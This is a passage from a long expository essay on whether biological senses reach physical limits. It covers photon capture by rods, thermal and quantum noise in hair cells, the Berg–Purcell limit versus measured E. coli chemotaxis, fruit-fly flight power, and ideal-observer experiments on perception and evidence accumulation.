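Much more light is lost on the way to the rods. Hecht's team estimated in 1942 that the cornea reflects about 4 per cent of the light, the lens and fluids of the eye stop about half of the rest, and the rods absorb at most a fifth of what reaches the retina. Of 100 photons at the cornea, about 48 would reach the retina and the rods would absorb at most about 10.

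*Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* defines the eye's quantum efficiency as the chance that a photon at the cornea produces a response. Tinsley and colleagues estimated a figure of 30 per cent that fits this definition, with a signal in the retina as the response, but their 6 per cent figure doesn't fit because it also includes photons lost in their apparatus.

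The camera in the same experiment detected about 95 per cent of the photons that struck its sensor. That figure excludes any losses in lenses before the sensor, so it is fairer to compare it with the retina alone, which absorbs perhaps a fifth of the photons that reach it. The camera and the retina are closer in their rates of false signals. The camera produced about 0.04 false counts per exposure across the nine pixels in use, or about 0.004 per pixel. A mouse rod that misfires 0.013 times per second also produces about 0.004 false events in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time over which the eye pools light at the threshold of vision.

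Rieke and Baylor (1998) judged that rods match or outdo man-made detectors in several ways. In their comparison, a rod produces about as few false counts as a pixel of a good camera, even at body temperature, but the camera catches far more of the light.

If shot noise is the only noise, an eye that uses 10 per cent of the photons reaching the cornea achieves about 32 per cent of the signal-to-noise ratio it would have if it used them all.

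The brain cannot recover information that sensory cells fail to capture. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (Ma, Laydevant and colleagues, 2026) cites the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no later processing can restore information that a detector missed. What happens before detection can still matter a great deal. The system in the paper shone patterns of light, chosen by training, on pictures of clothing and sorted the pictures into ten categories with 73 per cent accuracy, using an average of 4.9 detected photons per picture.

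More pigment would let an eye absorb more light, but the pigment would also misfire more often. Bocchero and Pahlberg's mice with half the usual rhodopsin had half as many false events and needed about twice as much light for the same response. Still, extra pigment should help at first, because the signal grows in proportion to the amount of pigment, while the scatter in the number of false events grows only as the square root of that amount. Cats and many other nocturnal animals also have a reflective layer behind the retina that sends unabsorbed light back through the rods. Humans lack this layer, so the human eye is clearly not at a hard limit for catching light, even among biological eyes.

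### Thermal motion in the hair bundle

A hair cell has a bundle of stiff projections on its upper surface. When vibration tilts the bundle, fine links between the projections pull on ion channels, and a current flows into the cell. Thermal motion in the surrounding fluid also moves the bundle, so the channels respond to heat as well as to sound.

The size of this jostling follows from a general rule of thermal physics. A spring with stiffness κ stores an energy of ½κx² when something moves it by x, and at temperature T heat supplies an average energy of ½kT. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement:

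x = √(kT/κ)

For a hair bundle with a stiffness of 1 millinewton per metre at body temperature, the thermal motion is √(4.3 × 10⁻²¹ / 10⁻³), or about 2 nanometres. Bergevin and colleagues report measurements of 3 to 4 nanometres in hair bundles from bullfrogs and turtles. They put the motion caused by the faintest audible sound at about 0.1 nanometres, measured at the basilar membrane, the strip of tissue that mammalian hair cells sit on. The thermal motion thus looks at least 20 times as large as the signal.

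But the 2 nanometres is the total thermal motion across all frequencies, and only the part near a pure tone's frequency has to interfere with hearing it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the thermal motion is spread evenly over 5,000 hertz. A listener who averages for 0.2 seconds can in principle separate out a band about 5 hertz wide, which contains a thousandth of the noise power. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so the noise in that band is 2/√1,000, or about 0.06 nanometres, slightly less than the amplitude of the tone. Combining 100 cells with independent noise would reduce the noise by another factor of ten.

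Averaging works for sound-sensitive cells because a tone moves many of them in a regular pattern over many cycles. It fails for rods in dim light because a photon affects one rod once, and the other rods contribute only noise.

Recordings of the hair cell's current show how much noise the cell adds to the motion of the bundle. Winfried Denk and Watt Webb reported in 1989 that thermal noise limited the signals of receptor cells in the inner ear, which would mean that the cells' own machinery added comparatively little. Later measurements indicated that the ion channels contribute more of the noise. In *Channel gating forces govern accuracy of mechano-electrical transduction in hair cells*, van Netten, Dinklo and colleagues (2003) measured the current of outer hair cells and its noise, and calculated how accurately an ideal observer could infer the bundle's position from the current. The accuracy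 was on the order of nanometres, so a single reading from one cell would miss the faintest audible motions.

According to van Netten and colleagues, the accuracy depends on the gating force, which links the opening of a channel to the movement of the bundle. Doubling the force would halve the error. They treated their result as a fundamental lower bound on the error, but the force now looks adjustable. *Electrical Control of the Transduction Channels' Gating Force in Mechanosensory Hair Cells* (Joliot, Stickel and Martin, 2026) reports that varying the voltage across the layer of hair cells changed the force by up to 100 per cent. A bound calculated from cells in one electrical state may therefore be too high or too low for the same cells in a living ear.

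### Whether amplification helps the ear to hear

The mammalian ear also has an amplifier. Outer hair cells change length in response to voltage, and by pushing in time with a sound they can increase its vibrations more than a hundredfold. This increase alone doesn't show that the amplifier is how people hear very faint sounds, because if it increased the noise as much as the signal, the signal would be no clearer.

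In *Physical Limits to Auditory Transduction of Hair-Cell Bundles*, Song, Lee and Ahn (2015) built an artificial hair bundle, a small springy strip made from a loop of copper and polyester. They tracked its movement with a laser and pushed it with a magnetic field. An electronic circuit supplied feedback, a push like the one that molecular motors are thought to give frogs' hair bundles. As the team increased the feedback towards the point where the strip began to vibrate on its own, the strip responded more strongly to a tone and became more selective for frequency. However, its noise grew along with its response, and the smallest force it could detect did not change.

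The explanation is that friction and thermal noise both come from collisions with surrounding molecules. Feedback can cancel the drag, but the collisions continue, and a device with less drag shakes more in response to them. This is a strong objection to the idea that a single active bundle can overcome thermal noise by amplifying the signal, but it doesn't settle what happens when a signal passes many amplifiers in a row.

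Altoè and Shera (2023), in *The Noise Within*, analysed that case. In the mammalian cochlea, the coiled tube that contains the hair cells, a sound travels as a wave along the basilar membrane and picks up noise along the way. They first considered a chain of n amplifiers, each of which multiplies whatever reaches it by g, with fresh noise of size γ entering at the start and after every stage. A signal that starts at size S ends at gⁿS, while the noise adds up to

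γ × √(1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g²ⁿ)

With ten stages and S and γ both equal to 1, a signal that isn't amplified (g = 1) stays at 1 while the noise grows to √11, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 1 to 0.30. If each stage doubles its input (g = 2), the signal grows to 1,024 and the noise to about 1,182, for a ratio of 0.87. Amplification makes the final ratio almost three times as high because the signal is already large when most of the noise enters. But even a very large gain could not raise the ratio above its starting value of 1.

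This largely reconciles the two results. An amplifier can protect a signal from noise that enters later, as in the chain, but it can't remove noise already mixed with the signal at the same frequency, as in Song and colleagues' strip.

The cochlea is more complicated than the chain, because noise travels along it in both directions. Amplification helps only if noise from beyond the point of detection cannot travel back and grow on the way. The cochlea roughly meets this condition, because a wave of a given frequency grows until it reaches its own place on the membrane and then dies out abruptly. In Altoè and Shera's model of a mouse cochlea, turning on the amplifier improved the signal-to-noise ratio by about 10 decibels at the most sensitive places, a factor of about three in amplitude. It brought no improvement near the entrance, where waves have little distance to grow.

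The size of the benefit in a real ear is uncertain. Altoè and Shera assumed that the noise sources were equally strong with the amplifier on and off. If active hair cells add noise, the benefit would be smaller. They also acknowledge that the strength of the main noise sources in the cochlea is unknown. Still, their account fits a 1997 measurement by Nuttall and colleagues, who found that a tone just loud enough to excite the auditory nerve made a guinea pig's basilar membrane vibrate about 15 decibels above the membrane's noise near that frequency. If amplification contributes 10 of those 15 decibels, a cochlea without it would have a margin of only about 5.

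The guinea pig result also shows that the popular claim that the ear hears below thermal noise depends heavily on which noise is measured. At threshold, the signal's amplitude was more than five times that of the noise in a narrow band around the tone. A similar signal looks very small compared with the total jitter of an isolated frog bundle.

Bergevin and colleagues give other reasons for calling that claim "unclear," besides the number of cells a listener uses. Nobody knows how far thermal noise moves the hair bundles in the cochlea of a living mammal. The frog and turtle measurements came from cells without the structures that normally rest on their bundles, and removing that load can change the motion considerably. The formula for thermal motion also assumes a passive bundle in balance with its surroundings, but a living ear uses energy to improve its performance. Their caution seems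 right. On present evidence, the ear may be close to a thermal limit, but nobody can calculate its efficiency against one.

### The claim that hearing reaches a quantum limit

In the 1980s, Bialek and Allan Schweitzer argued that the ear's sensitivity reaches the limit set by quantum mechanics, which imposes a minimum noise on any measurement of position, even at absolute zero. At audible frequencies this minimum is normally far too small to matter. At 1 kilohertz, the thermal energy kT is more than six billion times the energy of one quantum of vibration. But Bialek had proposed that active feedback could keep a hair bundle out of thermal equilibrium with its surroundings and suppress its thermal noise until only the quantum noise remained.

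Cartwright (2022), in *Quantum noise may limit the mechanosensory sensitivity of cilia*, describes two estimates of quantum noise in the ear by Bialek and Schweitzer. In 1985, they estimated the noise as equivalent to a fluid movement of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, close to their estimate of the smallest movement the ear can detect. If so, hearing would have reached a limit that no amplifier could overcome. Their correction a year later used revised values for the mechanical properties of the hair bundle and reduced the estimate to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, which is 300 times smaller and far below the threshold of hearing.

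Cartwright finds nothing wrong with the physical argument and thinks it might apply to cells in the early embryo. The ear had appeared to perform at the limit because of poor estimates of a few properties of the bundle. In his 2012 textbook, Bialek conceded that he had failed to show that quantum limits matter for hearing.

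## Whole-organism measurements: bacterial navigation and insect flight

A bacterium is a single cell, so experimenters can follow a signal from molecules arriving at its surface to its swimming. For almost fifty years, biophysicists cited bacterial navigation as a leading example of a sense at its physical limit. Direct measurements now show that it performs far below that limit. Insects have a similar reputation for efficient flight. Researchers can check this by comparing the power a fly uses with the minimum it needs to stay in the air.

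### How accurately a cell could count molecules

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards amino acids and other useful chemicals, known as attractants. This behaviour is called chemotaxis. Berg and Purcell (1977), in *Physics of Chemoreception*, asked how accurately a cell could measure the concentration of an attractant when the molecules reach it at random. Mugler and Rose (2026), in *Cell sensing*, give a short version of the derivation, for a cell of size a in a liquid with c molecules per unit of volume:

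1. At any moment about ca³ molecules are near the cell. This number varies by its square root, as with any shot noise.
2. A second count taken immediately would find the same molecules. New ones replace them in about the time a molecule takes to drift across the cell, which is a²/D, where D measures how fast the molecules diffuse.
3. In a time t the cell can therefore make about Dt/a² independent counts, which together include about caDt molecules.
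4. The relative error is one divided by the square root of that total:

δc/c ≈ 1/√(caDt)

A concentration of 1 micromolar is about 600 molecules per cubic micrometre. A small attractant molecule has a diffusion coefficient, D, of about 1,000 square micrometres per second, so a cell 1 micrometre in radius could count about 600,000 molecules per second. Measuring the concentration with an error of 1 per cent requires counting 10,000 molecules, which takes about 0.017 seconds. Berg and Purcell included a numerical factor that this estimate omits, and got about 0.01 seconds.

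They also found that a cell could come close to this accuracy with few receptors. A molecule that bumps into a cell usually does so many more times before it drifts away, so it has many chances to hit a receptor. About 3,100 receptors, spread evenly, would catch half as many molecules as a completely absorbent surface, while covering less than a thousandth of the cell.

### Why bacteria seemed nearly optimal

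*E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration of attractant is rising, the bacterium tends to swim longer before it tumbles, so it must compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago.

A longer run makes this comparison easier because the change in concentration grows in proportion to the time T, while the counting error shrinks as 1/√T. The ratio of change to error therefore grows as T^(3/2). But collisions with water molecules turn the bacterium to a random heading within a few seconds, which limits T.

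Berg and Purcell calculated how long an ideal cell would need to detect the change in concentration in several experiments where bacteria had responded to weak gradients. The times ranged from 0.09 seconds for glutamate to 1.4 seconds for galactose. Real runs last about a second, and a cell that needed five seconds could hardly navigate. They concluded that the machinery of chemotaxis was "nearly optimum".

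They had calculated what an ideal cell could detect in a one-second run, but had not measured what a real bacterium detects. To apply the calculation to real bacteria, they assumed that a bacterium must judge correctly, on each run, whether the concentration is rising. If a bacterium can navigate with much poorer judgement, its one-second runs are not evidence that it has a good sensor.

Later researchers treated the conclusion as established. Bialek and Setayeshgar wrote in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* that Berg and Purcell "showed" that noise in counting molecules directly limits chemotaxis.

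### Measuring what a bacterium knows

In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison between *E. coli*'s sensing accuracy and the limit set by random molecule arrivals. *Nature Physics* published the paper in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

The team first had to determine what a bacterium needs to measure to navigate. In shallow gradients, the useful signal is the relative rate at which the concentration c changes along the cell's path, which is the time derivative of log c. Even a perfect measurement of the concentration alone would not indicate which way to swim. If the concentration changes by a fraction g per unit of distance, the signal equals g times the cell's velocity in the uphill direction of the gradient.

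The team then calculated how much information about the current signal an ideal cell could extract from all the molecules that had reached it. In shallow gradients the rate is about γ/(4τ), where

γ = 2rg²σ²τ³

Here r is the number of molecules that arrive per second, σ is the cell's typical speed along the gradient and τ is how long it keeps roughly the same heading. γ is a signal-to-noise ratio of power. It grows as τ³ because it is the square of the ratio that Berg and Purcell found to grow as T^(3/2). In 1 micromolar aspartate, the attractant in these experiments, r is about 120,000 per second, σ about 12 micrometres per second and τ about 1.2 seconds. If the concentration changes by 5 per cent per millimetre, γ is about 0.15.

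To find out how much of this information gets into the cell, the team measured the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors. Attractant lowers CheA's activity, which makes the cell less likely to tumble. They put fluorescent tags on two proteins that bind to each other when CheA is active. When they bind, energy passes from one tag to the other and changes the colour of the light the tags give off, an effect called FRET (Förster resonance energy transfer).

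The team first tracked free-swimming bacteria to learn what signals they normally encounter. It then immobilized other bacteria in a small flow chamber and repeatedly raised or lowered the aspartate concentration slightly to measure how strongly CheA responded. Finally, it held the concentration constant and recorded how much CheA's activity still fluctuated. From these measurements, the team calculated how well an ideal observer could infer the signal from CheA's activity alone.

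In very shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at most about 1.4 per cent of the information available from the arriving molecules. This share was highest near 1 micromolar and lower at 0.1 and 10 micromolar. It rose to about 10 per cent when the concentration changed by 40 per cent per millimetre, although the sensor itself was no better. An ideal cell already does well in a strong gradient and gains less as the gradient steepens further, so a poor sensor falls less far behind.

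Internal noise limits the bacterium's sensing. Most of the information is lost to slow fluctuations in CheA's activity, which last about nine seconds and are much larger than the noise from molecule arrivals.

This evidence is much stronger than Berg and Purcell's, though it has gaps. The team measured swimming, response and noise in different cells, so it had to estimate how much individuals vary. By that estimate, a cell at the 95th percentile might come about five times closer to the limit than a typical one, but it would still be far from it. FRET also couldn't follow the fastest fluctuations in CheA's activity. The team assumed these were as small as physics allows, so any error in that assumption would make the true efficiency even lower.

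The 1.4 per cent would also be lower against a stricter limit. *E. coli* packs its receptors into dense clusters, and Mattingly and colleagues calculated the limit for a cluster about 60 nanometres in radius. By Berg and Purcell's formulas, a cell 1 micrometre in radius that absorbed molecules over its whole surface would catch about 50 times as many as the cluster would. Compared with that cell, *E. coli* would be about 0.03 per cent efficient in shallow gradients.

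The bacterium's receptors are clustered, whereas Berg and Purcell reasoned that they would be spread widely over the cell if bacteria were nearly optimal. As Mattingly and colleagues point out, this clustering suggests that counting molecules is not what limits the bacterium.

The team also identified the faulty assumption, which was Berg and Purcell's requirement that a cell judge each run correctly. In the team's notation, this requirement means that γ must exceed 16/3, or about 5.3, but simulated bacteria climbed a gradient in which γ was only 0.15. Their many errors largely cancelled out, while their slight bias in the right direction added up from run to run.

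### Whether a better sensor would help

According to Mattingly and colleagues, a bacterium's climbing speed grows as the square root of its information rate. An ideal cell that swam at the same speed as *E. coli* would therefore climb about three times as fast where *E. coli* is 10 per cent efficient, and about ten times as fast where it is 1 per cent efficient. Simulations of both kinds of cell agreed with the rule.

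Although *E. coli* gathers information inefficiently, it makes fairly good use of the little it has. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) found that cells climbed real gradients at about 66 per cent of the highest speed possible with the information in CheA's activity. That information is roughly a hundredth of a bit per second in a gradient about a centimetre long, whereas a cell would need a whole bit per run to tell whether it was heading up or down.

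In a commentary on the new measurements, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) replied that bacteria may not need more information. He offered several reasons, some better than others.

Berg and Purcell found that a cell needs receptors on only a small part of its surface. This explains how a cell can catch enough molecules, but is not relevant to the information it loses after catching them.

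Endres also cites work by Douglas Brumley and colleagues on the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii*. In their fitted model, very different levels of noise changed the climbing speed by only a few per cent. If the same were true of *E. coli*, a better sensor would help it little. Mattingly and colleagues' simulations suggest otherwise, but Endres objects that their work relies mainly on information theory, and he calls for simulations with more biochemical detail.

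His best argument is that climbing a steady gradient may be the wrong task for judging a bacterium. Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola have argued that bacteria use a strategy that secures the highest minimum intake of attractant, whatever pattern of concentration they meet. Noise can also produce occasional very long runs, which help a cell explore when food is patchy. Human vision looked much better in tests of discrimination than of detection, and bacteria might also look better on another task.

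But nobody has shown that *E. coli* is close to a physical limit on any of these other tasks. Endres suggests why selection may have tolerated a poor sensor, but his reasons don't change the measured shortfall. Mattingly and colleagues propose measuring the information rate in individual cells and in mutants. If any of them came close to the limit, biological components would evidently be good enough to reach it, and the usual shortfall would have to come from competing tasks or the resources that better sensing requires.

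### Other cells, and how the examples were chosen

Researchers may have overrated *Vibrio ordalii*, as they did *E. coli*. Brumley's team had estimated that it senses chemicals to within a factor of about six of the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues object that the calculation assumed an ideal cell starts afresh every 0.1 seconds, when it could average over the roughly 0.45 seconds that the signal persists. Because the signal-to-noise ratio grows as the cube of the averaging time, this raises the limit by a factor of 4.5³, or about 90, and would put the bacterium more than 500 times below it.

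Mugler and Rose's review describes a wide range of cases:

| Cell and signal | Comparison with the calculated limit | What the limit assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, change in attractant | Encodes about 1 to 10 per cent of the available information | Perfect use of each molecule that reaches the receptor cluster |
| Amoeba, difference in attractant between its two ends | Would need at least 3 seconds of averaging, about as long as it takes to respond | Perfect comparison of the molecules at each end |
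| Cancer cell, slow flow of fluid | Would need at least 15 hours for an error of 30 per cent, about as long as it takes to migrate | The cell detects flow through molecules that it releases itself, at the measured rate |
| Some bacteria, temperature | Error of about 10 per cent, compared with a few parts in a million | Only the natural fluctuations of heat in the surrounding water |

Temperature sensing is the extreme case. The heat in even a tiny volume of water fluctuates very little, and by Mugler and Rose's formula, a cell a few micrometres across could in principle measure temperature to a few parts in a million in about a microsecond. Some bacteria sense temperature through proteins that join in pairs, but they have so few of these proteins that the measurement is tens of thousands of times less accurate. Certain snakes do much better. Nerve cells in their heat-sensing organs respond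 to changes of a thousandth of a degree, probably by combining the responses of many ion channels, each of which responds only to changes of about one degree.

The evidence for the amoeba and the cancer cell resembles Berg and Purcell's. In each case, researchers calculated how long an ideal cell would need and found that the real cell takes about that long. But a cell might take that long for other reasons, such as the time it needs to rearrange its internal skeleton.

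A further test with cancer cells supports the proposed mechanism. If cells find their way by detecting molecules that they release themselves, crowding should interfere, because each cell would also detect its neighbours' molecules. The theory predicted that this would happen above about 50 cells per cubic millimetre. Cells at that density moved downstream, as expected, while cells at five times the density moved upstream, apparently because they also sense the pressure of the flow. The limit would change if the cell released more molecules, so it is a limit for one design rather than a physical limit on sensing flow.

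Bialek left open whether the famous cases are typical. They are probably a selected sample, because physicists tend to calculate a limit where they already suspect it matters, and a rod cell that responds to one photon makes a better example than a bacterium that misjudges temperature by 10 per cent. Mugler and Rose write that cells come impressively close to the limits in many cases, but their review also includes two signals, temperature and fluid flow, for which noise in the signal itself hardly matters.

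This kind of selection weakens any claim about what evolution usually achieves, though a single well-measured case is still enough to show that living tissue can approach a physical limit. To estimate how often senses approach their limits, someone would have to choose senses without knowing how well they perform, then measure them all in the same way. Without such a survey, the contrast between the senses and thought may partly come from comparing the best senses with ordinary thinking.

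### The least power that keeps a fly in the air

A hovering insect stays up by pushing air down. Suppose that its wings push air of density ρ through an area A at speed v. The mass of air that passes each second is ρAv, and the air speeds up to 2v further below the wings. The upward force is the mass per second times the final speed, or 2ρAv². For an insect of weight W to hover, this force must equal W, so v = √(W/(2ρA)). The power is the force times the speed at which the air passes the wings:

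P = W × √(W/(2ρA))

A 1-milligram fly weighs about 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ newtons. If its wings are 2.5 millimetres long and sweep a full circle, the circle's area A is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ square metres. The air then moves through the circle at 0.46 metres per second, and the minimum power is about 4.5 microwatts. If the wings sweep only two-thirds of the circle, the minimum rises to 5.5 microwatts.

This minimum depends on wing size. Wings twice as long would sweep four times the area and halve the power, so weight alone sets no useful minimum. The formula also assumes that the air flows down evenly and that the wings meet no friction. Friction matters a great deal to a fly, because air is effectively much stickier for an insect this small than for a large bird.

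Fruit flies use much more power to fly than the physical minimum. When flies in a virtual-reality arena produced as much lift as they could, their aerodynamic efficiency (the minimum power needed for that lift divided by the power the wings delivered to the air) was about 26 per cent. Their muscles turned only 9 to 10 per cent of the energy they used into mechanical work, as estimated from the carbon dioxide the flies released. Barton, Ayer and colleagues found in *Flight muscle properties and aerodynamic performance of Drosophila expressing a flightin transgene* that both efficiencies were similar in normal flies and in two strains with an added gene for a flight-muscle protein, although the altered strains had less lift to spare.

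If the same efficiencies applied to the 1-milligram fly while it hovered, its wings would deliver about 17 microwatts to the air and its muscles would use about 180 microwatts. The fly would then be about 26 per cent efficient by mechanical power and 2.5 per cent efficient by metabolic power. These figures are rough because a fly at full effort may not be as efficient as one that is hovering.

### Muscles and springs

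In 1995, Dickinson and Lighton reached a similar figure for muscle in *Muscle efficiency and elastic storage in the flight motor of Drosophila*. They measured fruit flies' gas exchange and wing motion at the same time, and estimated that the muscles were about 10 per cent efficient. They concluded that insects may save energy through a springy thorax, the middle part of the body that holds the wings, rather than through unusually efficient muscles.

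A spring helps because a flapping wing has to stop and reverse hundreds of times a second. Without a spring, the muscles must accelerate the wing on each stroke, and some of its kinetic energy is lost when it stops. A spring can store that energy and return it on the next stroke. At resonance, when the wing beats at the natural frequency of the wing and spring together, a perfect spring supplies all the force needed to reverse the wing, and the muscles need only replace the energy lost to the air.

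The share of the wing's energy that the spring must store depends on the wing's weight and speed. Suppose that a stroke loses 10 units of energy to the air, half while the wing speeds up and half while it slows down. If accelerating the wing takes 5.5 units, the wing gives up those 5.5 units as it slows, and 5 of them do useful work against the air. That leaves 0.5 units, so a spring that can store a tenth of the wing's energy is enough. If accelerating the wing takes 20 units, 15 remain, and the spring must store three-quarters of the wing's energy.

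This helps reconcile two conclusions that seem to conflict. Ellington (1985) calculated in *Power and Efficiency of Insect Flight Muscle* that insect muscles have enough power to push the air but not to accelerate the wings as well, unless the insect has good elastic storage. Dickinson and Lighton found that as little as 10 per cent elastic storage might be enough to minimise the energy used in flight in fruit flies. Both can be right if the energy needed to accelerate the wings, relative to the energy lost to the air, is small in fruit flies and larger in other insects.

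The estimate of 9 to 10 per cent muscle efficiency for flies in the arena assumed perfect elastic storage. If the spring loses some energy, the muscles must do extra work to swing the wings, and their true efficiency is higher.

For larger insects, *Indirect actuation reduces flight power requirements in Manduca sexta via elastic energy* (Gau, Gravish and Sponberg, 2019) cites estimates that a perfect spring could reduce the total power a hawkmoth needs by up to 20 to 35 per cent. Those estimates came from studies of airflow, and Gau and colleagues noted that direct mechanical measurements of the thorax in flight conditions were lacking. Even the largest of these savings is modest compared with the 90 per cent of energy that a fruit fly's muscles do not turn into work.

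Flight is therefore not near a physical limit, at least in fruit flies. Whether it is near the best that flapping wings can do is a separate question, because the formula for P leaves out the friction that real wings cannot avoid. Answering it would require searching possible wing motions for the one that supports the fly with the least power, and the efficiency figures don't do this. Some parts seem well tuned and others don't. Bumblebee flight muscles work near the frequency at which they produce the most power, but they don't lengthen and shorten by the best distance for power. On this evidence, insect flight may be a good solution for an animal built from muscle and a springy shell, but it is not a good example of evolution reaching the limits of physics.

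### Calling a system optimal from a calculation

The formula for hovering power has caused less confusion than the Berg–Purcell formula because nobody could mistake its result, 4.5 microwatts, for a measurement of a fly. Researchers had to measure the fly's gas exchange and wing motion to find its efficiency. For bacteria, the calculated time happened to match the length of a run, so it was easy to mistake for a measurement. That mistake lasted for decades, partly because nobody could observe what a single bacterium had registered about its surroundings.

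Bialek proposed deriving biological mechanisms by assuming near-optimal performance. This method worked for the lenses of insect eyes, but for *E. coli* it predicted receptors spread over the whole cell, whereas the real receptors are clustered. The method is still useful if researchers treat a failed prediction as evidence that the system is not optimal. Mattingly and colleagues similarly point out that they could not have discovered how far the bacterium falls short of its limit without a calculation of that limit.

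Without this example, the case that some senses approach physical limits can still rest on rods and on the fly's motion-sensitive neuron, in which experimenters measured the noise. The more important point for the comparison with thought is that specialists believed for almost fifty years that a sense was near its limit when it was using about a hundredth of the available information. If they could be so wrong about a single cell with a well-defined task, a calculation showing that human reasoning is about as good as it needs to be would be very weak evidence about how good reasoning could become.

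## Experiments that compare perception and judgement with an ideal observer

Ideal-observer experiments, unlike Berg and Purcell's work on bacteria, measure performance as well as calculating its limit. The experimenter controls how much information a task contains, so the method works for judgements as well as sensations and allows a fairer comparison between the senses and thought than most other evidence.

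### Combining sight and touch

Suppose that a person estimates the height of a block in millimetres, once by touch and once by sight. Both estimates are right on average, but the errors of touch have a variance of 4 and the errors of sight a variance of 1. An ideal observer gives each estimate a weight in inverse proportion to its variance, which here means 0.2 for touch and 0.8 for sight. If the errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

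0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8

No other weighting does better. A plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using sight alone.

A person who ignored touch would have a variance of 1, and so would still be 80 per cent efficient by variance. High efficiency is therefore weak evidence that someone is doing the ideal calculation. The test is more informative when the two senses are equally noisy, because combining them then gives half the variance of using either alone.

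In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks ran this test on four people, who judged the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. The researchers varied the visual noise so that sight was better than touch in some conditions and worse in others. They measured each sense separately and used the results to predict how people would perform with both, with no adjustable parameters. People relied on sight when the image was clear and shifted towards touch as it got noisier, and their combined judgements were about as precise as predicted.

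That makes them close to 100 per cent efficient by variance, but only relative to an optimum predicted from their performance with each sense alone. If a person's fingers lose nine-tenths of the available information, the predicted optimum includes that loss. The experiment therefore shows that the brain combines the two signals well, but it doesn't show that either signal is near a physical limit.

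### Motion in the fly's brain

A stricter test has to include the noise at the input. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck could do this for H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, because they also recorded from the fly's light receptors. H1's response to small, sudden steps came within a factor of two of the optimum. But natural motion is continuous, so they also moved a pattern at a randomly varying velocity and tried to reconstruct the velocity from H1's electrical pulses. They replaced each pulse with a curve of fixed shape, added the curves, and chose the shape that gave the smallest error in one part of the recording.

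Bialek reports that in the rest of the recording, the power of the errors was within a factor of two of the limit set by receptor noise and optical blur, over a broad range of frequencies. By this measure, H1 was at least 50 per cent efficient. When the team changed the contrast of the pattern, the errors changed as the limit predicted, so the match was not a coincidence at one contrast.

From other recordings, Grewe, Kretzberg and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Impact of photon noise on the reliability of a motion-sensitive neuron* that noise inside the fly is more likely than photon noise to limit H1's reliability. They added random flicker to a moving pattern. If photon noise were the main disturbance, flicker of similar strength to that noise should have altered the timing of H1's pulses, but only much stronger flicker did.

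The two findings may be compatible. Bialek's limit is based on the measured noise of the receptors, which count photons less perfectly at high frequencies. H1 could therefore make nearly the best use of its receptors even if they fall short of the photon limit. The conditions also matter, because *Statistical Reliability of a Blowfly Movement-Sensitive Neuron* (de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek, 1991) claimed a close approach to the limit only "under favorable conditions".

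Outdoor recordings give some support to the idea that photon noise limits motion vision in flies. In *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008) rotated flies in daylight, using motion modelled on real flights. The motion-sensitive neuron H1 carried slightly more information in stronger light, even when each receptor was already detecting about a million photons per second. But receptors also respond faster in brighter light, so lower photon noise may not explain the gain.

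The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. Grewe, Weckström and colleagues (2007), in *Information and Discriminability as Measures of Reliability of Sensory Coding*, applied several standard measures of reliability to the same recordings from blowfly receptors and found that they led to very different conclusions. "Within a factor of two" fairly summarises Bialek's measurements, but it isn't a settled figure for the fly's whole visual system.

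A system with little noise can still do the wrong calculation. In clear conditions, a fly could find the velocity of a pattern by dividing the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across space. Noise makes this unreliable, because a small error in a small divisor produces a large error in the answer. In poor conditions, the best estimate comes from multiplying the signals of neighbouring receptors, although doubling the contrast then quadruples the estimated speed even if the true speed is unchanged.

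De Ruyter van Steveninck's group built a 187-pixel camera that imitates a fly's eye and carried it through woods to find out which conditions flies meet. Bialek reported in 2026 that most of the data fell in the range where the multiplying method is close to the best possible. So a fly that misjudges speed in this way may be making the best estimate available. The detailed comparison with real neurons is unfinished, and Bialek conceded in 2002 that it was hard to name any behaviour for which a fly needs such precise estimates.

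### Patterns in random dots

Experimenters can rarely measure the noise in a person's receptors, but they can add enough randomness to a picture to outweigh the noise in the eye. Horace Barlow did this in the late 1970s with patterns of random dots. In one task, people judged which of two patterns came from the source with the higher average density. If the averages are 100 and 120 dots, the counts vary so much between patterns that even a perfect counter would choose correctly only about 91 per cent of the time.

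Barlow found that people were at best about 50 per cent efficient, which means they did as well as an ideal observer who saw half of the dots. At that efficiency, they would be right about 83 per cent of the time in this example.

Barlow and a colleague also tested how well people notice that a pattern of dots tends to be symmetrical about an axis. This is closer to thinking, since the observer has to compare dots in distant parts of the picture. Bialek describes human performance as within a factor of two of the statistical limit, measured by the ratio of signal to noise. Barlow's figure of about 25 per cent is the same result measured by the number of dots used. These experiments used very few observers and show what a practised person can do rather than what people typically do.

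### Adding up evidence over time

In *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013) played irregular clicks from the left and right to 19 rats and three people, who had to choose the side with more clicks. Four other people did a visual version with flashes.

The random timing let the team separate noise in taking in the clicks, which grows with the number of clicks, from noise in remembering the running total, which grows with time. In 13 of the 19 rats and all seven people, the best estimate of the memory noise was zero. The team also checked this directly by comparing trials with the same numbers of clicks. A noisy memory should have made the longer trials harder, but a rat whose data they show in detail did better on them.

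"Optimally" in the title refers to the memory and the roughly equal weight given to early and late clicks, not to the final score. In human listeners, each click added noise with a variance of about 0.5 clicks². Over 40 clicks, the variance reaches 20, which is a typical error of about 4.5 clicks. A person who heard 22 clicks on one side and 18 on the other would therefore choose correctly only about 81 per cent of the time, while an exact counter would always be right.

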